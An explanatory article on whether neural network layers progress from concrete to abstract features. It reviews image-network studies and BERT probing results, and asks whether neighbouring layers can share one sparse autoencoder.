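# Feature hierarchy across the layers of neural networks, and whether neighbouring layers can be analysed as one unit

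## What does it mean to say that deeper layers learn abstractions?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a sequence of computing steps called layers. Researchers have long described the layers as progressing from concrete features to abstract ones. On this account, the first layers of an image network respond to edges and patches of colour and the last ones to dogs and bicycles, while the early layers of a language model represent which words are present and later ones represent what the sentence means. This pattern is usually called the feature hierarchy. Most citations for it are to Zeiler and Fergus (2014), on image networks, and Jawahar and colleagues (2019), on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018.

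The pattern has since become useful in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Large language models have dozens of layers, and analysing each one separately takes a lot of resources. If neighbouring layers do similar work, an analyst might be able to treat several of them as one unit. Whether the hierarchy justifies this depends partly on what "layer", "feature" and "abstract" mean, and people have used the last two loosely.

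### Layers, and what passes between them

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input. A layer's depth is its position counted from the input. Its relative depth is that position divided by the number of layers, so layer 6 of 12 and layer 48 of 96 both have a relative depth of 0.5.

A convolutional network, the standard design for images in the 2010s, slides small filters over a picture. Each filter gives a high number wherever the patch beneath it matches a learned pattern. The next layer slides its own filters over the resulting maps and so detects patterns of patterns. Between some layers a pooling step keeps one summary number for each small neighbourhood, such as the strongest response. In the plain version of this design, each layer's output replaces its input:

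$$h_\ell = F_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the function that layer computes. Layer 5 depends on layer 3 only through the output of layer 4. The activation vectors may also change length from one layer to the next, and the 200th number at layer 3 need not correspond to the 200th number at layer 4.

Transformers, the design behind most current language models, work differently. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector called an embedding. It then keeps one running vector for each token position all the way up. A transformer layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that acts on each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the running vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026),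 in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update in two lines, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The next vector equals the current one plus the attention output plus the MLP output. Applying the rule repeatedly from the embedding $h_0$ gives

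$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right)$$

so the activation at any layer is the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a channel through which all layers communicate. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and they saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons do exactly that. The idea of adding rather than replacing is older than transformers. Later image networks called ResNets have it too, though they also apply non-linear functions to the stream itself.

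Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which biases comparisons of neighbouring layers towards similarity, whatever the layers represent. Suppose the stream at some position has length 10 and the next layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. The new vector points about 5.7 degrees away from the old one. Dividing that angle by 180 degrees gives an angular distance of roughly 0.03, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 0.5 means perpendicular, so the two layers look almost identical. This example assumes a small update, and the size of updates in real models has to be measured.

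The transformer's residual stream is a sum of layer outputs, so neighbouring layers share a lot of content, but this does not guarantee that a tool fitted to one layer will work on the next. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt points out that the activation of any network can be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs. If each layer replaces its input, the latest output has weight one and all the earlier ones have weight zero. In a transformer, the later terms of the sum also depend on the earlier ones. If an experimenter adds a vector $v$ to the stream at layer 10, the stream at layer 15 does not just shift by $v$, because every MLP and normalisation step in between responds non-linearly to the change. Hewitt advises researchers to judge such tools by their empirical results rather than by the architecture.

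Transformers also differ in what their top layers do. BERT is an encoder, so at each position it can use the words on both sides, and it was trained mainly to fill in hidden words. GPT-3 and most current chat models predict the next token and can use only the text so far. Elhage and colleagues analyse only models of this second kind. In a next-token model, the final vector at the word "Barack" is used to predict the following word, probably "Obama", whereas in BERT the final vector at a hidden word is used to predict that same word. A finding about BERT's last layers may therefore not carry over to a model whose last layers prepare a next-token prediction.

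### Features, probes and sparse autoencoders

A feature usually means a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this token is a plural noun" or "there is fur here". Early researchers looked for features in single neurons. They found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is called polysemanticity, so researchers began to look at directions in activation space instead. If the unit vector $d$ is the direction for plural nouns, the dot product $d \cdot h$ measures how strongly the activation $h$ expresses that property.

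Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard. They define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects it, so that turning the feature up or down changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They leave open whether the structure is a line or a curved surface. They also warn that finding one direction for a concept does not rule out others, because a model may encode a concept such as refusal across several layers and components at once. A feature may then have no single layer, which is a problem for any theory that sorts features by depth.

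The older tool for locating properties is the probe, a small classifier trained on the activations of one layer. A linear probe for plural nouns computes

$$p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b)$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for plural nouns and close to 0 for everything else. To study depth, the researcher trains a separate probe at every layer and compares the accuracies. In this way people have tested for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length, among much else. A good score shows that the property is readable from the layer. It does not show that the network makes any use of it.

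A poor probe score is harder to interpret. The sentence contains all the information about its grammar that any layer could extract, since the layers have no other input. Depth changes how easily a simple classifier can extract that information from a single vector. If probe accuracy rises towards the middle of a network, the information is therefore becoming easier to extract, and a more powerful probe could flatten the curve.

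Probes can find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of properties and learns its own dictionary of directions from the activations. In the form that Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, give, an encoder first turns an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers into a longer vector $f(x)$ of $m$ numbers:

$$f(x) = \sigma\left(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\right)$$

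A decoder then rebuilds the activation from it:

$$\hat{x} = W_d\, f(x) + b_d$$

The matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ come from training, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one direction in the dictionary, and each entry of $f(x)$, called a latent, states how much of that direction the activation contains. Training minimises

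$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_s$$

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises using too many latents. The norm $s$ is either the sum of the latents' sizes or a count of the non-zero ones, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest latents. With luck a latent fires on something a person can recognise, but nothing in the formula requires it, so a latent is a candidate for a feature and still needs checking.

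Researchers normally train one SAE per layer. Each activation in Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and Ghilardi and colleagues calculate that an SAE with 32 times as many latents has about 1.07 billion parameters. A full set for the model's 32 layers would have some 34 billion parameters, about four times as many as the model itself. Reducing that total is the main reason researchers want to share one SAE among several layers.

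### What "abstract" can mean

The idea that depth brings abstraction predates all of these tools. In *Representation Learning*, a review from the early years of deep learning, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) list assumptions that a learning method might usefully build in. One is that the world can be described by a hierarchy of concepts, with abstract ones defined in terms of less abstract ones. They give two arguments for depth. The first is that a deep network can re-use intermediate results, because the number of paths through it can grow exponentially with depth, and for some families of functions a deep network is exponentially more efficient than a shallow one. The second is that deep networks can "potentially" yield more abstract features, meaning features "more removed from the data". Theorems support the re-use argument, but they concern what deep networks can express. Which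 features training produces at layer 3, for example, is an empirical question that the word "potentially" leaves open.

That short passage mixes several ideas, one of which is composition. Edges make up corners and textures, these make up wheels and ears, and those parts make up objects. Composition needs non-linear steps because, as Bengio and colleagues note, a stack of linear operations is equivalent to a single linear operation.

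Abstraction can also mean invariance. The activation of a dog detector should stay the same when the dog moves slightly or the light changes, while that of an edge detector should not. Researchers can measure this directly by altering the input and recording how much the activation changes. Pooling gives convolutional networks some of this invariance by design. Transformer language models normally have no such step between layers, and their residual stream keeps earlier content by default, so part of the reason to expect a hierarchy in image networks does not apply to them.

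Bengio and colleagues distinguish invariance from disentangling the factors behind the data. Invariant features discard information, whereas a disentangled representation keeps it and represents factors such as object shape, lighting and shadow separately. They favour disentangling as much as possible, since nobody knows in advance which details a later task will need. A deep layer that met their ideal would still carry plenty of low-level information, organised more conveniently.

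For language, people usually have a third contrast in mind, between a word's identity and its meaning in context. Whether a token is the string "bank" is low-level in this sense, and whether it refers to a river bank is high-level. People usually place syntax somewhere in between, following the order of topics in linguistics textbooks. Sometimes "low-level" just means close to the input, in the sense that few processing steps separate the feature from the raw data or that the raw data is easy to recover from it.

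These readings often agree, which is why the loose usage survives, but they can also disagree. Most linguistic classifications count sentence length as a surface property, yet it is abstract in other senses, because it stays the same when every word is swapped for another and no single word reveals it. A next-token model's guess "Obama" is the identity of a specific word, which is concrete, yet it may come at the very end of the computation. A study that finds "abstraction increasing with depth" has therefore shown it for the measure it used, and provides only indirect evidence for the other readings.

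### From the hierarchy to groups of layers

Ghilardi and colleagues take the step from hierarchy to grouping in their introduction. Their method, they write, follows from observations that "nearby neural network layers tend to learn similar levels of representations", for which they cite Zeiler and Fergus and Jawahar and colleagues among others. They add that shallow layers typically capture low-level features and that deeper layers "are believed to learn high-level abstractions". Direct evidence that adjacent layers of language models encode similar information comes in as a further reason. Four separate claims are at work here:

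- Ordering: features become more abstract with depth, on some stated measure of abstraction.
- Similarity: the activations of neighbouring layers resemble each other.
- Stages: the layers fall into runs with a shared function, and recognisable boundaries set the runs apart.
- Sharing: one tool, such as a single SAE, can serve a whole group of layers without losing much.

Two layers may represent properties at the same level of abstraction but in unrelated directions, so ordering layers by abstraction does not show that neighbouring layers are similar. Suppose layer 5 encodes plural nouns along one direction and layer 6 encodes them along another at right angles to it. An SAE latent that responds only to the first direction would not detect plural nouns at layer 6. In a plain convolutional network, where the vectors at successive layers can have different numbers of dimensions, the angle between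 two layers' directions may not be defined. A residual stream gives all layers a common space in which directions can be compared, but the networks Zeiler and Fergus studied did not have one.

Nor do ordering and similarity together deliver stages. Take two imaginary networks of nine layers, and give each layer a score for how abstract its features are. Let the score also stand in for its position in activation space, so that layers with close scores have similar activations:

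Network A: 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90

Network B: 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.86, 0.88, 0.90

Both networks become more abstract with depth. In network A, the steps between neighbouring layers are all small and the same size, so there is no more reason to place a boundary after layer 3 than after layer 4. Network B has small steps of 0.02 and two jumps of 0.34, which divide its layers into three stages. A clustering program set to find three groups will return three for either network, so getting groups from it is not evidence that a network has stages.

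Varying the number of groups is more informative. Going from three groups to two raises the widest spread inside a group from 0.2 to 0.4 in network A, and from 0.04 to 0.42 in network B. Statisticians call a sudden bend in the curve, like network B's, an elbow. Ghilardi and colleagues name the lack of a clear elbow as a limitation of their work, since it left them without a precise way to choose the number of groups. Their result looks more like network A than network B, but this is weak evidence because most of their tests used Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 layers.

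Neighbouring layers can share an SAE even if the network has no distinct stages. If a spread of 0.2 is tolerable, one SAE could serve layers 1 to 3 of network A well, or layers 2 to 4 equally well. Drift limits this sharing because small differences between neighbouring layers can add up. If each of nine layers lies at an angular distance of 0.05 from the next, the first and last may be as much as 0.4 apart, which is nearly perpendicular. In practice, whether layers can be grouped therefore depends on the distance between the two most dissimilar ones, and that distance does not measure how abstract their features are.

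## What did Zeiler and Fergus see in an image network, and has it held up?

In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 classes. Its error rate was 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Researchers could display its first-layer filters as small pictures, because those filters act directly on pixels, but they had few ways to interpret the layers above. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013; usually cited as 2014, when it appeared at a conference) presented a way to trace an activation at any layer back to the pixels that caused it.

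### The network and the deconvnet

The network has eight layers and closely resembles AlexNet. Layer 1 takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and slides 96 filters over it, each 7 by 7 pixels, in steps of two pixels. Each filter produces a grid of responses called a feature map. The layer then sets negative responses to zero, keeps only the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood (max pooling) and rescales the maps relative to each other. Layers 2 to 5 perform similar operations. In layers 6 and 7 every unit takes input from the whole image, and layer 8 turns the result into a probability for each class. Zeiler and Fergus trained the network on 1.3 million labelled photographs for about 12 days on one graphics card.

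Their visualisation tool, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet, runs the same operations backwards. To find out what caused a strong response in layer 4, for example, they proceeded as follows:

1. Pass an image through the network. At every max-pooling step, record which position held the largest value. These records are the "switches".
2. Keep the one activation of interest and set all others in its layer to zero.
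3. Unpool: put each value back at the position that the switch recorded, with zeros around it.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Filter: apply the layer's own filters in transposed form, which means flipping each one vertically and horizontally. This spreads each value back over the patch it came from.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the pixels.

The switches are necessary because pooling discards the position of the value it keeps. If a neighbourhood holds the values 1, 5, 2 and 0, pooling passes on only the 5. The switch records where the 5 was, so the deconvnet can restore 0, 5, 0, 0, but it cannot recover the 1 and the 2. The result is a partial reconstruction of one photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out.

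A single reconstruction is hard to interpret. If a feature map responds most strongly to a brown dog facing left, it might be detecting dogs, brown fur or things that face left. Zeiler and Fergus therefore showed reconstructions of each map's nine strongest activations across the validation images, next to the original image patches. The map responds strongly despite any differences among the nine. The patches for one layer-5 map seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions showed that the map was responding to the grass in the background.

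### What the pictures and tests showed

Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 responded to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to printed text. The maps in layer 4 were more specific to particular classes, showing features such as dog faces and birds' legs, and those in layer 5 showed whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. Later papers cite this sequence. It is based on a random selection of maps from each layer, which Zeiler and Fergus described in words without counting how many of the layer's maps fitted the description.

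Zeiler and Fergus measured invariance at only two depths, layers 1 and 7. They shifted, rotated and rescaled five images and recorded how much the activation vector changed at each layer. Small transformations had a dramatic effect at layer 1 and a much weaker one at layer 7. The network's final output was stable when an object moved or changed size, but generally not when it rotated. During training, the lower layers converged within a few passes through the data, while the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50.

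Zeiler and Fergus also tested whether the reconstructions identified the right part of the image. They slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the activity of the strongest layer-5 map, which fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the reconstruction. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". The strongest layer-5 map did not always respond to the part of the image that mattered most for the classification. In a photograph of a car, it responded to text on the bodywork, while the classification depended most on the wheel.

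Near the end of the paper is a comparison that covers most of the layers. Zeiler and Fergus kept the network up to a given layer, froze it and trained a simple linear classifier on its activations to recognise the objects in two other image collections. This is a form of probing. The numbers are percentages of correct answers:

| Highest layer kept | Caltech-101 | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 24.6 |
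| 2 | 66.2 | 39.6 |
| 3 | 72.3 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 76.6 | 51.3 |
| 5 | 86.2 | 65.6 |
| 7 | 85.5 | 71.7 |

They read this as a steady improvement with depth. That is right for Caltech-256, but on Caltech-101 accuracy levels off after layer 5, and the small drop at layer 7 is within the margin of error. The gains are also uneven, and on both datasets the largest are from layer 1 to 2 and from layer 4 to 5. The table measures how easily a linear classifier can tell object classes apart. A network trained to classify objects should make that easier from layer to layer, whether or not its intermediate features match anyone's idea of textures and parts.

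In a less often cited experiment, Zeiler and Fergus removed layers from their copy of AlexNet and retrained it from scratch. With all its layers, the network's five best guesses missed the correct class 18.1% of the time. This rose only to 22.1% without layers 3 and 4 and 22.4% without layers 6 and 7, but it reached 50.1% without all four. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that overall depth matters more than any individual section. The network evidently does not need one layer dedicated to textures and another to parts.

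### Counting features and transplanting layers

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the verbal descriptions with a score. They assembled a set of images in which people had marked the regions showing nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit, meaning one filter and its feature map, they marked the regions $M$ where its activation was in the top 0.5%. They then compared these with the labelled regions $L$ for a concept, adding up over all images $x$:

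$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum_x |M(x) \cap L(x)|}{\sum_x |M(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

This ratio, intersection over union, is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. A unit counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the ratio exceeded 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the concept covers 300 and they share 40, the ratio is 40/360, or 0.11, which is well above the threshold. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated layers 1 and 2, and more object and part detectors appeared in layer 5.

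To check the automatic labels, the team compared them with descriptions that people had written for the units of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the work, breaks down by type the units whose descriptions other people confirmed:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
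| Units with a confirmed description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |

Materials and scenes make up the rest. Colour falls from 63% of the described units to 6%, and objects rise from 4% to 59%, so the broad ordering holds. The labels for individual layers hold up less well. Zeiler and Fergus associated layer 3 with textures, but here object units already outnumber texture units at that layer, and the number of texture units peaks at layer 4. Parts do not come before objects either, perhaps partly because people more readily call something a "dog" than a "left foreleg".

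A deeper network gives slightly better evidence that parts come before objects. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined the units of VGG-16, which has 13 convolutional layers, after training it on scenes. Units in the last of these layers matched 51 classes of object and 22 kinds of part. Units two layers earlier matched 28 classes of object and 25 kinds of part, the most parts of any layer. To test whether the network uses these units, the researchers switched off the four of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer that were most important for "ski resort". These four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees, and without them accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Switching off the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%, and hardly affected accuracy over all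 scenes.

The same study included a network that generates pictures of kitchens from random numbers. The units that matched the most objects and parts were in the middle, at layer 5 of 15, because the last layers have to produce pixels. Depth by itself therefore does not bring abstraction. It does in an image classifier because the later layers move away from pixels and towards class names. The training task matters too. In *Network Dissection*, AlexNets trained without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors in their last convolutional layer.

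Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured how far each layer's features are tied to one task. They divided the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into halves A and B and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first $n$ layers of network A, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify B. If the resulting network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied features were general. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from network B.

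Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, layer 3 slightly less well, and layers 4 to 7 showed a clear loss. Specialisation was only part of the reason. In the control, the copied layers came from a network trained on the same classes, yet accuracy still fell if the cut was in the middle, especially after layer 4 or 5. Neighbouring layers had adapted to each other during training, and training new upper layers did not restore the match. This mismatch caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, while specialisation caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. When one half contained man-made things and the other natural ones, the loss at layer 7 was 25%, compared with 8% for random halves.

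These experiments support a gradual shift from general to specific features, which is related to abstraction but is not the same thing. They also show that the middle layers depend closely on one another. That is some reason to study those layers together, but it does not make their activations similar.

### Doubts about the pictures

Judging nine images by eye depends heavily on the viewer's interpretation, and the deconvnet's switches also carry the layout of a particular photograph into the reconstruction. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without max pooling, and therefore without switches. The deconvnet still gave usable pictures for the first three layers, but produced no recognisable structure for higher layers. Springenberg and colleagues concluded that the original method does not directly visualise learned features, because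 its pictures depend on the input image.

Their explanation of the failure nevertheless agrees with Zeiler and Fergus. They argue that higher layers are more invariant, so no single picture represents what activates a unit, and a reasonable reconstruction requires an input image. They proposed guided backpropagation instead, which also blocks the backward signal wherever the original activation was zero. It gave sharper pictures and worked without switches. Robert Geirhos and his co-authors later examined the "(un)reliability of feature visualizations" more generally in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023).

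A more basic objection is to the focus on single units. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the images that most strongly activated a unit with the images whose activations pointed furthest along a random direction, which mixes many units. The two sets seemed equally coherent, both in AlexNet and in a network trained on handwritten digits. If any direction looks meaningful, the patterns people find in single units are weak evidence of how the network organises its information.

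Bau and colleagues tested this in *Network Dissection* by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer, which mixes the units but preserves all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. In the longer account, the team retrained the upper layers on rotated activations, and the network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% without rotation. Single units are therefore more interpretable than random directions, although the network can classify about as well without that alignment. Szegedy and colleagues probably got a different result because they looked only at the top images, while Bau's team scored each unit over the whole dataset. One random mixture looked like a convincing head detector in its top images but matched heads less well across the full set. Zeiler and Fergus's top nine images could mislead in the same way.

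Single units are easier to interpret than random directions, but they may not be the best directions to examine. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) lists polysemantic neurons among its reasons for treating features as directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) sets out a procedure for scoring directions in image networks, whether they come from neurons or from an algorithm such as sparse coding. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" broadly, for a neuron, a channel, a direction or a latent of a sparse autoencoder. The choice of unit matters for the hierarchy because counts of interpretable neurons miss features that are spread over several neurons. If features are spread to different degrees in early and late layers, the counts could distort the trend with depth.

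The other major challenge concerns what the "object" features detect. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) cite Zeiler and Fergus as support for what they call the shape hypothesis, which holds that networks combine edges into increasingly complex shapes until they can recognise an object. They tested this with 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet, the closest relative of the network that Zeiler and Fergus studied, 42.9%.

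This bias comes largely from the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the textures in ImageNet with the styles of randomly chosen paintings and trained ResNet-50 on the altered images, the network's share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. They also tested modified versions of ResNet-50 that could use only small patches of an image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, such a network had the right class among its top five predictions 70.0% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for the full network. A classifier can evidently classify many ImageNet images correctly without assembling whole objects. Work on this bias continues with *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026), which is about measuring and strengthening the preference for shape.

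Geirhos and colleagues tested the networks' final classifications, not individual layers, so their results do not overturn the ordering. Dog fur is still more specific to a class than an edge is. But they weaken the interpretation of layer 5 as a place where parts combine into objects, because a map that responds to nine dogs in nine poses may be detecting either the shape of a dog or its fur.

### What is special about convolutional networks

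Part of the pattern follows from the design. A unit's receptive field is the area of the image that can influence it, and in a convolutional network this area grows with every filtering or pooling step. If a step uses windows $k$ positions wide on a map whose neighbouring positions lie $j$ pixels apart in the image, the width $r$ of the receptive field grows as

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + (k-1)\,j$$

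Zeiler and Fergus used filters 7 positions wide in layer 1, 5 in layer 2 and 3 in layers 3 to 5. Together with the pooling steps, these give receptive fields 7, 27, 75, 107 and 139 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. A layer-1 unit receives only 49 pixels, so no amount of training would let it detect a keyboard that fills half the photograph. Hadji and Wildes (2018) write in their review, *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, that larger receptive fields allow deeper layers to represent more abstract characteristics of the input.

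The design makes the hierarchy possible, but the network must be trained to form it. When Yosinski and colleagues gave the first three or more layers random filters and trained only the rest, accuracy dropped almost to chance, even though the receptive fields still grew with depth as before. The design also does not determine which layer a feature appears in. In Springenberg and colleagues' network, the striped edge filters usually found in the first layer appeared only in the third.

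Zeiler and Fergus's network also lacks a residual stream, so nothing carries an edge detector's response unchanged from layer 1 to layer 5. Vision transformers, by contrast, treat each patch of an image as a token and use the same residual design as language models. Their attention can also reach across the whole image from the first layer.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared vision transformers with ResNets by scoring how similarly two layers represent the same set of images. In the ResNets, lower and higher layers fell into distinct stages. The transformers' layers were much more alike, even between the lower and higher parts of the network. The lowest quarter of a transformer's layers corresponded roughly to the lower half of a ResNet's. In the lowest transformer layers, some attention heads (the separate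 attention units within a layer) focused on nearby patches and others on the whole image, while in the highest layers all of them focused on the whole image.

A transformer's early layers don't have to process images locally, but in the better-performing models they learned to. When Raghu and colleagues trained large transformers on ImageNet alone instead of a collection of about 300 million images, the lower layers did not learn to attend locally, and the models performed much worse. Starting with local detail therefore seems to help with recognising images, and is not just a result of using convolution.

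The uniformity of the layers has a different source, the skip connections, which carry the running vector past each layer's computation. ResNets have skip connections too, so comparing them with transformers does not isolate the effect of a residual stream, but Raghu and colleagues found that the connections had far more influence in transformers. They then trained transformers with the skip connections missing from one chosen block. The layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, although accuracy fell by only about 4% when the block was in the middle.

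## What did Jawahar et al. find in BERT, and do their numbers show three zones?

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (2019), Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah concluded that BERT's lower layers encode surface features of a sentence, its middle layers syntax and its upper layers semantics. Researchers still treat this order as established. For example, *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) describes BERT-like models as learning a hierarchy that mirrors the classical language-processing pipeline, in which a program tags the words, then parses the sentence, then works out its meaning.

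### The ten tasks

Jawahar and colleagues studied BERT-base, which has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. BERT receives each sentence with a special classification token in front of it, and the activation at that token serves as a summary of the whole input. At every layer, they trained probes on this activation for ten surface, syntactic and semantic tasks from SentEval, a public toolkit for testing sentence representations. For comparison, they ran the same probes on an untrained BERT with random weights. In the table, the gain is the trained model's accuracy minus the untrained model's at the same layer, and the numbers in brackets are layers.

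| Task | What the probe has to determine | Type | Accuracy at layer 1 | Best accuracy | Accuracy at layer 12 | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentLen | length of the sentence | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (3) | 69.5 | 3.9 (3) |
| WC | which word it contains | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (4) | 49.1 | 69.6 (4) |
| TreeDepth | depth of its syntax tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (6) | 34.7 | 13.0 (6) |
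| TopConst | sequence of its top-level phrases | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (7) | 76.5 | 39.8 (9, 10) |
| BShift | whether two neighbouring words have swapped places | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (9) | 86.4 | 37.1 (9) |
| Tense | tense of the main clause | semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (9) | 89.5 | 28.0 (9) |
| SubjNum | whether its subject is singular or plural | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (6) | 84.0 | 22.9 (9) |
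| ObjNum | whether its object is singular or plural | semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (7) | 78.7 | 26.3 (1) |
| SOMO | whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (12) | 65.2 | 15.3 (12) |
| CoordInv | whether two coordinated clauses have swapped places | semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (9) | 74.9 | 28.9 (9) |

Sentence length fits the hierarchy. Probing accuracy for it falls from 96.2% at layer 3 to 69.5% at layer 12, while accuracy for the untrained model stays between 90.9% and 92.5% at every layer. Training therefore made sentence length harder to predict from the upper layers. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that the trained model stores more complex information there at the expense of such basic features.

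The low score for word content at layer 1 has a different cause. The classification token is the same in every sentence, so its vector holds no information about the other words until attention adds some. A probe could identify the word only 24.9% of the time after layer 1, but 65.0% after layer 2, even though word identity is a very superficial property. The scores for the lowest layers therefore partly measure how much information attention has gathered at that token.

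### Are there three zones?

Jawahar and colleagues did not average their results by category. The averages and comparisons below are new arithmetic on their published figures.

Accuracy peaks at layers 3 and 4 for the surface tasks (mean 3.5), at 6, 7 and 9 for the syntactic tasks (mean 7.3), and at 6, 7, 9, 9 and 12 for the semantic tasks (mean 8.6). The means are in the expected order, but a semantic task also peaks at each of the three layers where a syntactic task peaks. If each syntactic task is paired with each semantic one, the semantic task peaks later in eight of the 15 pairs, earlier in three and at the same layer in four. Much of the difference between the syntactic and semantic means comes from one semantic task, SOMO, without which the semantic mean is 7.75.

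Some of these peaks mean little. Accuracy on tense varies by only 0.5 points from layer 5 to layer 12, so its "best layer" could easily be any of the eight. Jawahar and colleagues give one figure per task and layer with no measure of spread, and retraining the probes might well move such a peak. The tense probe also already reaches 85.9% at layer 2, where the probe for swapped words, a supposedly lower-level syntactic task, reaches only 55.8%.

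Ranking layers by their gain over the untrained model changes which layer is best for some tasks. The best layer moves from 7 to 9 (tied with 10) for top-level phrases, from 6 to 9 for subject number, and from 7 to 1 for object number. The mean best layer is then 8.0 for both syntactic and semantic tasks, which closes the gap between them.

The object-number result at layer 1 is odd, however. The gain there implies that the untrained model scored 50.4%, no better than guessing, but it scored between 60.3% and 63.7% at every other layer. Perhaps that one probe failed to train. Without this value, object number has its largest gain at layer 7, which restores a gap of 8.0 against 9.2. The case for separate syntactic and semantic zones should not depend on whether one value is included.

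The gain is also an imperfect measure of what a layer adds. *Conditional probing* (2021) shows formally that subtracting a baseline's score compares two totals without isolating new information. If probes on the trained and untrained models each get 70% of sentences right, but different ones, the gain is zero, even though a probe with access to both models would do better than either.

Tense and number are arguably matters of grammar, and counting them as syntactic makes the hierarchy look stronger. The mean best layer by accuracy is then 7.3 for the six syntactic tasks and 10.5 for the two remaining semantic tasks, SOMO and CoordInv. Two tasks are too few to establish a zone, and BShift, a syntactic task, peaks at layer 9, as CoordInv does. Still, the overlap in the original table may be partly due to how its tasks are labelled.

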